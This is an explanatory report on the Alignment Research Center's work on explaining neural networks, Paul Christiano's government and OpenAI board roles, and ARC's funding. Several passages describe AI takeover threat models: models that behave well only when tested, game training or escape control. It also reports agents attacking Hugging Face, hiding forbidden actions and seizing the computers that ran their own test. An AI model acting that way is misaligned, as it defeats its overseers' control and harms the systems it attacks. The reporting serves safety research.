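In November 2025 ARC had this algorithm, a proof for very wide networks of fixed depth that it was still checking, and an experiment in which the method was competitive with sampling. ARC has since published a paper on the algorithm. By June 2026 Winer was describing it as more efficient than sampling and one of ARC's best results. The guarantee holds on average over random weights, so the method may do badly on a particular network. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* extends the geometric approach to other random problems, including estimating the number of solutions to a random logic puzzle and the permanent of a random matrix. The permanent is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs.

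In every problem ARC had solved by November 2025, the explanation was empty. A random network has no learned structure to explain, so the estimator needs only the weights. These results show that analysis can compete with sampling on networks without learned structure, but they do not test whether explanations of trained networks exist or help.

ARC had made less progress on trained networks. It studied networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the last set of weights. ARC can no longer safely keep the low-order statistics and drop the rest, because training can make any of them large. Instead, it writes the network as a polynomial and expresses the statistics it needs as an infinite sum of products of the coefficients. It puts the coefficients in the explanation and believes it can learn them during training. In November 2025 it could compute the sum by brute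 force if the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was still looking for a faster way. Neyman said the finished algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice.

### Why there should be anything to find

ARC expects explanations to exist because of its 2022 conjecture that nothing in mathematics is true by sheer coincidence, an idea the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle. One of Winer's examples is a reversible circuit, which shuffles its possible inputs. With 3 bits there are 8 inputs and 40,320 ways to shuffle them, so a random shuffle has a 1 in 40,320 chance of leaving every input in place. With 10 bits, the number of ways has more than 2,600 digits. Anyone who found a 10-bit circuit that returned every input unchanged would look for a cause, such as the second half undoing the first.

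The *Heuristic explanations* entry in a review of AI safety research lists Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, which applies the idea to computation, and a follow-up by John Dunbar that uses wide neural networks as a baseline. Beyond the idea itself, ARC needs explanations that are not much longer than the thing they explain and are in a form that an algorithm can use.

Matolcsi thought the principle doubtful but possible, and his best counterexample was the Hadamard conjecture. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Nearly all mathematicians expect one to exist for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has noticed. This one case does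 not refute the principle, but it shows how hard the principle is to refute, because its defenders can always say that people haven't looked long enough for an explanation.

In August 2026 Christiano returned to ARC and made the case again in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026). He observes that if a simulation of billiard balls shows them favouring one side of the table, physicists eventually work out why, and their calculations then agree with the result. Nobody can do this for a large language model's success rate on a set of mathematics problems. He bets that language models differ from billiard balls only in being more complicated.

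His other bet, which he considers much riskier and gives less than even odds, is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it. If that is right, gradient descent, which finds the behaviour, could also find the explanation. The history of mathematics offers some support, since people have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and explained most of them by hand. But nobody had to explain those patterns with no more effort than it took to discover them, and some, like the Hadamard conjecture, have gone unexplained for far longer than they took to find.

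### Winer's pipeline

Winer was speaking for himself, but his June 2026 account is the clearest statement of how ARC hopes to get from estimates to a safe model:

1. Watch a model's training and record each piece of structure as training adds it.
2. Turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator.
3. Use the estimator, with a description of the inputs the model will meet, to estimate how often it would cause a catastrophe.
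4. Train the model further until the estimate is acceptably small.

The last step is the kind of training that Wu and Hilton had hoped for, which needs no example of the failure.

Winer wants to watch the training because scrambled circuits were a problem for the backdoor work. If a model's weights were scrambled in the same way, no analysis of the finished model could succeed, but someone who had watched the structure form might still have a record of it. With this approach, ARC could not explain a model whose training it had not watched. Matolcsi noted that a company might only adapt a base model it had trained years earlier, and ARC might then have to ask it to retrain from scratch.

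The estimators are the only part of the pipeline that exists, and they work mostly for networks with random weights. Winer said that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag". His best guess was that the advice should be a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, has a very short description consisting of the rules, the learning algorithm and the random numbers it used, but recreating AlphaZero from that description takes as long as training it. Longer descriptions might make this faster, and a series of increasingly long ones might give an estimator the information it needs.

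The estimator must also cope with real inputs, which nobody can describe exactly. ARC allows itself to sample these because, unlike the model's weights, they have not been shaped by training to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them. (Winer makes an exception for deliberately poisoned data.) If inputs follow a bell curve of known width and unknown average, one can estimate the average from a sample and then calculate the model's behaviour. The error falls with sample size at the same rate as in ordinary testing, but it starts out smaller. ARC had spent little time on harder versions of the problem.

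Christiano's 2026 reply to Matolcsi on brute facts relies on the same division between model and world. In 2025 ARC thought it might have to treat some facts of pure logic as brute facts, such as the rule of thumb that a queen is worth nine pawns, but Christiano wrote that it no longer thinks so. ARC now expects to explain everything that happens inside a computation, including how much a chess program's chances fall when it loses its queen, and to take only facts about the outside world as given. It prefers simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack". "This model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a reasonable learner would not adopt it as a fact about the world.

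He also thought that ARC no longer had to choose what a limited explanation should cover. It now wants one explanation of the whole model, perhaps as large as the model, with unimportant details left for the estimator to work out when someone asks about them. This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025. Christiano described the new position as bolder and easier to prove wrong. It also makes the plan depend even more on explaining a trained network, which ARC had not yet done.

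A model trained against an estimate may also learn to exploit the estimator's mistakes. Winer argues that the advice given to the estimator would record everything the model learns. If a model's plan relied on a chemical reaction unknown to science, the advice would include that reaction and the estimate would account for its consequences. In the ELK report, relying on human operators with AI assistants failed because they might learn less than the predictor. If ARC can build it, Winer's estimator would keep up with the model by learning from the same training process.

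The plan also requires a definition of catastrophe. Winer called this the most neglected part of the agenda and did not expect ARC to be able to test any method for it for years. Christiano suggested using the estimator to estimate the probability that things would look horribly wrong if people investigated, which should jump when a model starts trying to take over. But the estimate would stay low if the model could take over without investigators noticing. This is the same problem as the tampered camera, and more accurate estimates don't solve it, because the probability is about what people would see.

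Anomaly detection was ARC's direct answer to the camera problem, but Winer treats it as an optional extra. He wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, that he could not begin to say how it would work, and that he doubted anyone else at ARC could. Some of his colleagues were still optimistic, but ARC had mostly set the idea aside while it tried to understand why models perform well at all.

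### AlgZoo and the white-box challenge

ARC has released AlgZoo, a set of very small networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks, as a test for anyone who claims they can explain a network. One of the networks has 432 weights and finds the position of the second-largest number in a list of ten, with an accuracy of about 95.3 per cent. To explain it by ARC's standard, one would have to derive that accuracy from the weights more efficiently than by testing the network on random lists.

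In August 2026 Christiano said ARC could not yet explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. He didn't think any other interpretability method could explain them either. Large language models have trillions of weights, but if a method worked automatically on a model with 432, the difference in size might matter less than it seems, because ARC hopes to handle bigger models by using more computing power. ARC does not yet have such a method.

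A reader of *Returning to ARC* replied that he had solved several of the AlgZoo models. According to a summary he had an AI system write, the 432-weight network errs only when two numbers next to each other in rank are too close for it to separate, and adding up those cases gives its accuracy exactly. The mechanism is plausible, but he kept the code private, so nobody could check the claim in public. The summary also gives 0.953019 for both the calculated and the sampled accuracy. Random sampling has random error, so an independent calculation should not match it to six decimal places. The two figures may come from the same inputs, in which case the method has described the network's mistakes on a sample rather than predicted them.

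ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to estimate a network's average output from its weights. A warm-up round used eight-layer MLPs. One entrant reported that language models had done almost all the work. The models started from ARC's third-order cumulant method, rewrote it, tried to improve it, and left a list of 69 rejected ideas. ARC designed that method for random weights, so a faster version would help with the part of the pipeline that is furthest along but would not by itself explain a trained network. The entry suggests that language models can do a good deal of this kind of research, because any proposed estimator gets a numerical score. ARC wants to use them in the same way, and in August it advertised for someone to lead the automation of its work.

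### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team was for years the best-known group trying to understand neural networks completely. It aimed to break models down into parts that people can interpret and to describe how the parts work together. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on the basic science of how models think and generalise.

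Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers learn less from reading what a model writes. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking" when they did it.

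The wider field had technical reasons too. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts how researchers learned in 2023 to match combinations of neurons with concepts, and raised tens of millions of dollars based on this work. By 2025 different teams were getting different results from the same model. A combination that seemed to represent God might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text unrelated to religion. Lie detectors built with this method generally did no better than simpler ones.

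A much larger group with direct access to frontier models has moved away from a similar ambition, which counts somewhat against ARC's plan. But many of the field's difficulties came from looking for parts that people could name, and ARC's explanations only need to be usable by an algorithm. ARC also judges an explanation by whether it predicts a number, so two teams with different accounts of the same network could compare their prediction errors.

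Christiano calls ARC's work the most promising single backup in case present methods fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman, but he does not think everyone should do it. He wants to drop any method whose cost grows faster than the cost of training. In August 2026 he wrote that if the project is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

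## Why did Christiano leave for government in 2024 and return in 2026?

After METR became independent, ARC was again a small group working on theory. Christiano left a few months later for a job closer to METR's work than to ARC's. In November 2023 the US Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, the agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards for American industry. The institute needed someone to run its tests of advanced AI models.

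### The objections at NIST

On 7 March 2024, before the government had announced Christiano's appointment, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists were threatening to resign over it. The report cited at least two anonymous sources with direct knowledge of the matter but did not say whether they worked at NIST. One alleged that the Commerce Department had rushed his hiring and that nobody had known about it until that day. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo reportedly chose him herself.

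The employees objected to his ties to effective altruism and longtermism, which they feared would compromise the institute's objectivity. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and longtermism is the related view that the long-term future should come first. Critics of effective altruism say its concern about a future AI catastrophe draws attention away from harms that people can already measure, such as bias and misinformation.

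Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, defended Christiano. President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST specific tasks, including work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and Kaushik called Christiano "extremely qualified" for them. But he also understood why NIST's scientists were uneasy. They were used to methodical, well-grounded measurement, and testing general-purpose models for hypothetical risks would be new to the institute. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider the appointment if it made NIST's best scientists quit.

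Kaushik's concern about method seems more serious than the complaint about Christiano's beliefs. Nobody quoted in the report named any work of his that those beliefs had distorted. But ARC's tests of GPT-4 were preliminary and used early versions of the model, and a standards agency would need more reliable tests.

### Two years in government

Raimondo went ahead with the appointment on 16 April 2024. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names Christiano head of AI safety, one of five new members of the leadership team under the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly. His job was to design and run tests of the most advanced models, mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, and to contribute guidance on running such tests and reducing the risks.

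The announcement does not give his reasons for taking the job, but one may be that it let him keep testing models, with government backing, after ARC had stopped. He had overseen Barnes's tests at ARC until her team left, and the department's summary of his career mentions them alongside ARC's theoretical work. He had also joined the advisory board of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023.

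Christiano stopped running ARC, and Jacob Hilton led the theory team while he was away. He also stepped down as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can choose some of the company's directors. Staying on would have been a conflict of interest, because his government job might have required him to test Anthropic's models.

Fortune (2025) reported in February, after Donald Trump had returned to office, that neither the institute nor NIST had a permanent head. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, and Kelly had announced her departure two weeks before the report. In June 2025, according to NIST, the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), removing "safety" from its name.

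Christiano stayed there as head of safety until 2026, according to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), and published little in those years. The change of administration probably did not cause him to leave, since he returned to ARC more than a year after the renaming and still works for CAISI part-time.

### The return to ARC

Christiano announced in *Returning to ARC* on 4 August 2026 that he was ARC's executive director again. Hilton stayed on as vice president of research. Christiano said ARC's research would be his main focus for the next six months. He would still spend one day a week at CAISI as a special government employee, a status for part-time advisers, and some time advising other governments and AI developers.

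He expected ARC to grow rapidly. It was advertising for someone to lead the automation of its research and for a chief of staff to manage hiring, fundraising, communication and everything else except the direction of that research. Another hiring round for researchers would follow within a few months.

Christiano wanted to explain why he was passing up other options for "an ambitious theoretical project" when so much pressing work needed doing. He did not claim that ARC's work was the most urgent in the field. His explanation starts with how he thinks today's training could go wrong.

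Developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks and penalise bad behaviour when they see it. The model may learn to avoid either bad behaviour or getting caught. A powerful model that has learned to avoid getting caught might escape human control so that it can cheat without a penalty. If the developers regained control and retrained it, they would be teaching it to stop them from regaining control next time.

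A model with ambitious goals of its own would be worse, though it might look better in tests. Christiano thinks current models can already detect when someone is testing them. A model that aimed to be widely deployed would behave perfectly in every test, so if training produced such a model, further training would make it more capable without correcting its goals.

He divides most current alignment research into three kinds, each of which could fail for a single underlying reason:

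- Some researchers adjust training so that models generalise in better ways. This fails if very capable models learn to game their training however developers set it up.
- Some try to make takeover attempts fail, or to avoid rewarding them, through monitoring and better-designed training. This fails once people cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out.
- Some try to detect misalignment. They may succeed and find that developers have no good way to fix what they have detected.

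Christiano guesses there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that developers could no longer use them to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

### Why start now?

If that happens, other safety work will have given people time to find a new approach. Christiano expects that time to be months or years. He thinks a four-year delay is less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger. People would be dealing with immediate threats, and AI systems might still be poor at strategy and open-ended conceptual research. Even good solutions from AI systems might come too fast for people to understand and trust.

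He therefore wants some researchers to work on a backup now. He expects AI methods to change less before broadly superhuman AI than they did in the past ten years. This is his answer to a common argument for waiting, that future methods may be so different that early work is wasted. He points to an essay he wrote in 2016, before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In it he guessed that developers might reach human-level AI by combining large neural networks with simple additions such as memory, and by using some form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. He thinks the essay describes 2026 well.

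The 2016 essay is decent evidence that one can anticipate the general form of AI systems, but weaker evidence that one can work out a safety method for them in advance. Christiano has tried to do that since 2021, and the approaches in the ELK report all ran into counterexamples. He also admits that the essay focused too much on inventing new methods and too little on scientific understanding, which he now thinks should make up the large majority of alignment work.

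He also doesn't think it would help much to wait and see how current methods fail. In his view, a model that tries to hack into Hugging Face to get a reward differs only in scale from one that tries to take over the US government, so researchers would learn little from the second failure that they hadn't learned from the first.

### Two bets and a 10 per cent chance

Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than producing it, which he thinks is less likely than not.

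He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent. To reach them, ARC would have to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently. Its methods would have to work on models trained on real data and separate what a model has learned about the world from how it computes. The explanations would also have to support accurate estimates, including answers to questions that no feasible amount of testing could settle. ARC would have to do all this before AI systems make human researchers obsolete. The deadline and the extra steps help explain why the figure is so far below the odds on the second bet.

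In 2021 Christiano had put the chance of a worst-case solution to ELK at 50 per cent. The two figures are not directly comparable because their targets differ, but he is clearly less optimistic about theory than when he founded ARC.

Christiano estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would lower the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent of its current value, for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent. This roughly matches his other figures. If success halved a 20 per cent risk, a 10 per cent chance of success would lower the risk by one percentage point on average. Some of that success might come later even without ARC's present work, which would bring the reduction closer to his 0.4 points.

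Nobody could measure a change of that size, and every number in the calculation is a guess. His case is easier to judge as an argument for spreading effort across many projects. He argues that if every safety project of similar size had a one in ten chance of a large effect, some would succeed. He thinks ARC might find out within 6 to 12 months that its approach is failing, a period that ends between February and August 2027.

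### What readers objected to

One reader could not see how existing methods might have a 70 to 80 per cent chance of lasting until broadly superhuman AI, since Christiano had written that they had not aligned the models of 2026. Christiano replied that his standard was whether developers could get competitive work from a system without a takeover. He added that current systems would not take over and that developers had not pushed existing methods close to their limits.

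The reader disagreed, arguing that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks loosely related to good behaviour. Companies that invested very different amounts in alignment had suffered recent hacking incidents at roughly similar rates. Some had supervised their best models so little that for weeks nobody noticed the models were attacking outside companies. Christiano answered that he counted even crude adjustments to training as existing methods, and that he was more optimistic about them than the reader was. They did not settle the disagreement. It matters for ARC because, if the reader is right, existing methods are much more likely to fail than Christiano thinks, and the world needs a backup more than he claims.

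In the same exchange, Christiano himself made an argument against ARC. He thinks it fairly likely that existing methods could work in principle but that AI will take over anyway because companies apply them badly. Someone who accepts this might do more good by improving how companies use existing methods. He told another reader that reducing this kind of failure is the default thing for a technical person to do.

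That reader had asked how a takeover could be so likely in worlds where existing methods work if Christiano's total estimate was also only about 20 to 30 per cent. Christiano replied that people might avoid a takeover even where existing methods fail, by finding new methods or agreeing not to build systems they cannot control.

One reader would have grouped ARC's approach with the first kind of research, which tries to improve how models generalise. Christiano partly agreed, but said that most researchers train a model on situations they can create and adjust the training in the hope that good behaviour carries over to other situations. ARC wants to estimate how the model would behave in situations nobody can create in a laboratory, and train on that estimate directly. The difference matters to him because ARC's method would probably still work even if every competitive way of training produced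 models that game their training.

Another reader asked why models that learn to game tests of their behaviour wouldn't learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that a deceptive model can behave exactly like an honest one throughout training, so no score based on behaviour can separate them. An explanation describes how the model reaches its answers, so training can penalise reasoning now if it would lead to bad behaviour later. This is a good reason to prefer explanations, but it assumes they are complete, and ARC cannot yet produce a complete explanation of even a very small trained network.

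A longer objection was that a complete explanation of a model would not settle whether it was aligned. Whether an assistant has done what a manager wanted depends on the manager's purpose, other people's interests and facts the manager may have got wrong, none of which is in the model's weights. Christiano did not answer this comment. The reader who had asked about gaming the explanations also asked how ARC would keep the intended meaning of a property when it turned an explanation into a training score. Christiano replied that ARC was working first on questions with exact definitions, and conceded that his ideas about the harder ones, such as what it means for a diamond to be present, were far from a complete account.

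One reader called the project a bet on P = NP, the unproved and widely doubted claim that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano said ARC might well fail, but that its project had little to do with P = NP. He did not respond to a reader who warned that compact explanations of how AI systems accomplish things could help people build more efficient ones. The same reader asked whether the plan would work for systems that keep learning after release, and another asked about large groups of interacting agents. Both questions are reasonable, because the plan starts from a record of one model's training, and about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

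### The OpenAI Foundation board

On 9 September 2026, five weeks after Christiano announced his return to ARC, the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to its Safety and Security Committee. The Foundation is the nonprofit that controls the company OpenAI, and the committee, chaired by Zico Kolter, governs safety practices at both. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reports that he joined both boards. The Foundation's own notice is more precise, listing him as a full member of its board and a non-voting observer on the company's.

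In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published the same day, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He was joining because he thought OpenAI could reduce that risk significantly if it did what the situation required. He did not want people to take the appointment as an endorsement or criticism of the company's safety practices, and thought they should judge every developer by behaviour and results that outsiders can check.

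The main danger he described was that AI systems would soon do all the work of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that this might be possible within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take anywhere from several months to several years. Better systems would then speed up the research that produces still better ones. He wrote that the first six months after that point could bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the transformer. Developers were training agents to get as much reward as they could, and recent incidents suggested to him that such agents might try to undermine human control. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent over the next year and 15 per cent over the next three, and warned that these figures expressed his beliefs and did not come from a model.

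This helps explain why he added the board seat to his work at ARC. ARC's plan is a long shot that would take years. If the danger might come within a year or two, decisions inside the companies matter more in the short run, and the committee gave him a say in some of them.

### The warnings of November 2026

BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano told journalists that October that RLHF, which he had helped to develop, would probably break down at some point. He again put ARC's chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50.

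From 9 to 11 November, Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, a series hosted by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. The first lecture covered why AI systems might try to take over, the second why they might succeed, and the third what to do about it. Christiano told the audience there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance of a takeover would be roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He expected the actual chance to be lower because he did not expect them to go quite that fast.

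Christiano drew heavily on the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents ended up controlling the computers that ran their own test. He and Wiblin describe the attack as following almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents did not go on to treat people as obstacles or aim for complete control.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano gave a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. He put the risk of a takeover in that year nearer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. This was probably an increase on his September estimate of 4 per cent, though he was speaking loosely. He had changed his mind about the speed of AI progress because AI systems had made startling advances in mathematics and computer science research, and because Anthropic and METR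 had reported data suggesting that the pace had roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months.

Christiano wanted the leading companies to pause work on better algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets from theft. If a company built a dangerous system and stopped to make it safe, a rival state such as China might steal the system and carry on the work, making it much harder for the company to remain paused.

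thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agreed with most of this but thought people worried too much about rivals catching up during a pause. He also expected many listeners to doubt that a more capable version of the Hugging Face attack would be hard to recover from. An agent might take over its test, get its reward and lose interest in further control, or people might notice in time. Christiano's forecast does depend on agents going further than they had in July, and nobody has seen one do so.

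The interview is also hard to reconcile with his reasons for returning to ARC. If superintelligence has a one in three chance of arriving within a year, the 6 to 12 months he gave ARC to find out whether its approach is failing could use up most of the time available. He could answer that there is a two in three chance that ARC has more than a year, and that a pause would add to it. But according to Patel's summary, Christiano hopes that AI systems will solve alignment themselves while their abilities are growing rapidly. In August, he had justified ARC partly by doubting that people could count on this.

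### Conflicts of interest

Christiano now advised a government body that tests AI models and sat on a committee that oversees OpenAI, whose models that body might test. The OpenAI Foundation said in a footnote to its notice that, as a government adviser, he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models.

The rule is broad, and sensibly so, because a director of OpenAI's parent also has an interest in how its competitors do on a government test. He could still advise CAISI on standards and research, but no longer on testing models, which was the work he knew best and what the government had hired him to do in 2024. The rule also cannot remove what he may already have learned at the institute about the models of OpenAI's competitors.

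Christiano left the Anthropic trust when he entered government in 2024. In 2026 he kept his government position and relied on recusal. A full-time head of safety and a one-day-a-week adviser are in different situations, but the earlier choice required outsiders to rely less on his word.

The same question arises for ARC, and the Foundation's notice does not address it. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 partly because he thought policy needed people outside the companies whom others would not see as partisans of a lab. His seat on the Foundation's board makes it harder for him to fill that role. In October he declined to discuss decisions by particular companies, and in November he insisted that he was speaking only for himself. BetaKit's headline, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), still identified him by his OpenAI role. His wife, Ajeya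 Cotra, works at METR, which investigates OpenAI's models, so he now has ties to most of the organisations that check the company's work.

However, a safety committee needs members who understand the technical problem and are willing to oppose the company. Christiano criticised the industry, including OpenAI, on the day he joined, and two months later he called for a pause that would cost OpenAI money. Nothing he has said publicly so far suggests that the appointment has softened his views. Outsiders cannot see what he argues for in the committee, where his influence would matter.

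### Divided time

ARC's difficulty is more practical, since Christiano, its executive director, divides his time. By October he also worked for CAISI, sat on the Foundation's board and its committee, and was preparing three public lectures. In August he had promised to make ARC's research his main focus for six months, and had not mentioned the OpenAI post. In November he and Wiblin still described ARC as his primary role, but nobody has published how he divides his week.

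ARC may lose less by this than it seems. Hilton had run the research for two years without Christiano and still directs it as vice president, and a chief of staff would take over much of the administration. The outside roles might also help ARC, because it needs companies to adopt what it discovers and few theorists are in a position to tell a leading company what its safety methods cannot do.

But he planned to keep directing the research himself, and that is the part of the job that most needs long stretches of attention. He had left OpenAI in 2021 because management was keeping him from that kind of work. In August he expected to have a clearer idea of ARC's prospects within a year, and he left open returning to more advisory work after the first six months.

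## Who paid for ARC, and how many people worked there?

Christiano ran ARC without pay for its first three years. According to Siviq, a website that republishes American charities' tax filings, ARC reported that he worked 60 hours a week as its president in 2021 and earned nothing. Intellispect, a similar site, has the same entry for 2022, and Cause IQ's *Alignment Research Center* lists no pay for him in 2023. ARC's early research would therefore have cost more than its accounts show if it had paid its director.

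A US charity of ARC's size has to file a public return, Form 990, every year, reporting its income, spending, assets and best-paid staff. It also has to name its large donors to the tax authority, but the public does not see those names. The returns are therefore good evidence of how much money ARC had, but not of where it came from.

### Income and spending

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Assets at year end | Do the figures include the evaluations team? | Copy of the return |
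|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from March) | $475,650 | $153,352 | $323,598 | No | Siviq |
| 2022 | $4,466,022 | $1,425,170 | $4,716,204 | Yes, from its start that year | Intellispect |
| 2023 | $10,043,597 | $6,272,135 | $7,411,763 | Yes, and it accounts for most of the spending | Cause IQ |
| 2024 | $5,219,369 | $9,054,183 | $3,691,533 | Yes, until May | Siviq |

Figures for 2025 and 2026 are missing. The tax authority received ARC's 2022 and 2023 returns on 15 November of the following year in each case. If ARC kept to that schedule, it filed its 2025 return in November 2026 and will file its 2026 return in late 2027.

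The theory team had less money than the table suggests. ARC wrote on its 2023 return, which Siviq also republishes, that the evaluations project had grown quickly and accounted for most of its expenses. Theory and administration together therefore cost less than about $3.1 million that year, ARC's best for donations.

ARC spent $1,880,951 on theory in 2024, according to its return for that year. The evaluations team spent about $2.1 million before it legally left ARC in May, five months after taking the name METR. ARC also transferred $4.55 million to the new organisation. Without that transfer, ARC would have had a surplus of about $700,000 for the year instead of a $3.8 million deficit.

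At the end of 2024 ARC had $3.3 million after debts, counting about $490,000 that METR still owed it. Administration cost about $530,000 that year, but part of this was for the evaluations team, so the theory team alone probably needed between $1.9 million and $2.4 million a year. ARC could have continued for roughly a year and a half without new donations, but it did not have the money for a large expansion.

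METR was already the bigger organisation in 2024. It spent $8.2 million that year, more than four times what ARC spent on theory, and received $13.6 million in revenue, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The revenue probably includes ARC's transfer, which would leave about $9 million from other sources.

### Where the money came from

Open Philanthropy lists two grants to ARC. The first, in March 2022, was $265,000 for general support. The second, in November 2022, was $1,250,000 over two years, according to *Alignment Research Center*, a page from Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was ARC's secretary and treasurer in 2022 but was no longer a director in 2024. ARC required its directors to disclose conflicts of interest every year.

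Two other charities made larger grants. Founders Pledge, through which entrepreneurs promise to donate part of what they earn from selling their companies, gave $1,846,000 for the evaluations team. Effective Ventures Foundation USA, which housed several effective altruism projects, gave $1,500,000 for general purposes. Cause IQ lists both grants without dates, and its public page counts four more without naming the givers.

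These four named grants add up to $4.86 million, about a quarter of the $20.2 million in donations that ARC reported for 2021 to 2024. Nobody has published who gave most of the rest, including the $475,650 that ARC raised in 2021, before Open Philanthropy's first grant. Open Philanthropy lists no grant to ARC after 2022, and none of these databases lists a donor who gave to ARC after METR left.

The 2024 return allows an estimate of how much came from a few large private donors. To qualify as a public charity, ARC has to show that it has a broad base of support, so it adds up how much each private donor gave over the period beyond 2 per cent of ARC's total income. That limit was about $404,000, and the excess came to $5.1 million. Private donors who exceeded the limit must therefore have given at least $5.5 million in total. The two grants from Good Ventures account for about $1.5 million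 of this, so at least $4 million came from other large private donors, whose names are confidential.

### Returning the FTX grant

In 2022 ARC accepted $1.25 million from the FTX Foundation, the charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The exchange collapsed that November, and its customers could not withdraw their money. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC announced that the grant "morally (if not legally) belongs to FTX customers or creditors" and that it intended to return it. ARC would set the money aside until it was clear how to return it responsibly, and might reconsider if customers unexpectedly recovered everything they had lost.

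ARC called this a particularly straightforward decision because it had not spent most of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent an FTX grant, especially on projects they would not otherwise have started, and that had less chance of raising more money.

The distinction is fair, but the sum was still large for ARC, almost as much as it spent in all of 2022. Good Ventures awarded its grant, which was exactly the same size, in the month FTX collapsed. It may have been a replacement, though neither organisation has said so publicly.

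ARC's 2022 tax return listed $1,250,000 under "other liabilities" without explanation. If this was the FTX money, ARC had already stopped treating it as its own, and its $4.5 million revenue for that year does not include it. The liability was gone from ARC's accounts by the end of 2023, so ARC probably repaid the money that year. In 2024 ARC added a note to its announcement saying it had returned the grant to the FTX bankruptcy estate, less legal and administrative expenses. It did not give the final amount.

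### Staff by year

The employee counts on the returns are much higher than the number of people working at ARC at any one time, because they include everyone who received wages during the year, even someone who stayed for a month. For 2023 and 2024, most of the people counted went to METR.

| Year | Employees on the return | Theory and leadership | Evaluations team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2 | Christiano (president), a first research intern | None |
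| 2022 | 8 | Christiano (president), Mark Xu (researcher), three summer interns | Six new staff |
| 2023 | 28 | Christiano (president), Xu, Jacob Hilton; two hires and five visiting researchers during the year | Beth Barnes, Hjalmar Wijk and others |
| 2024 | 38 | Hilton (president), Xu, Eric Neyman, David Matolcsi, Victor Lecomte (researchers); three full-time hires and about eight visitors during the year | Lucas Sato and others, until May |
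| 2025 | No return | Four permanent members and up to three temporary ones | None |
| 2026 | No return | Christiano (executive director), Hilton (vice president of research), Lecomte, Wilson Wu, Mike Winer (researchers) | None |

The table's list of names is incomplete because a return lists only directors, officers and the best-paid employees. The hires of 2023 and 2024 may include some of the people named beside them. The 2026 names come from ARC's page at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with experienced mentors. That page lists only mentors, so Xu and Neyman, who are not on it, may still have been working at ARC.

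The 2025 figures come from an October 2025 copy of an ARC job page. ARC also wrote there that it had paused hiring in April and expected to resume around August, so the text, and perhaps the count, is probably several months older than the copy.

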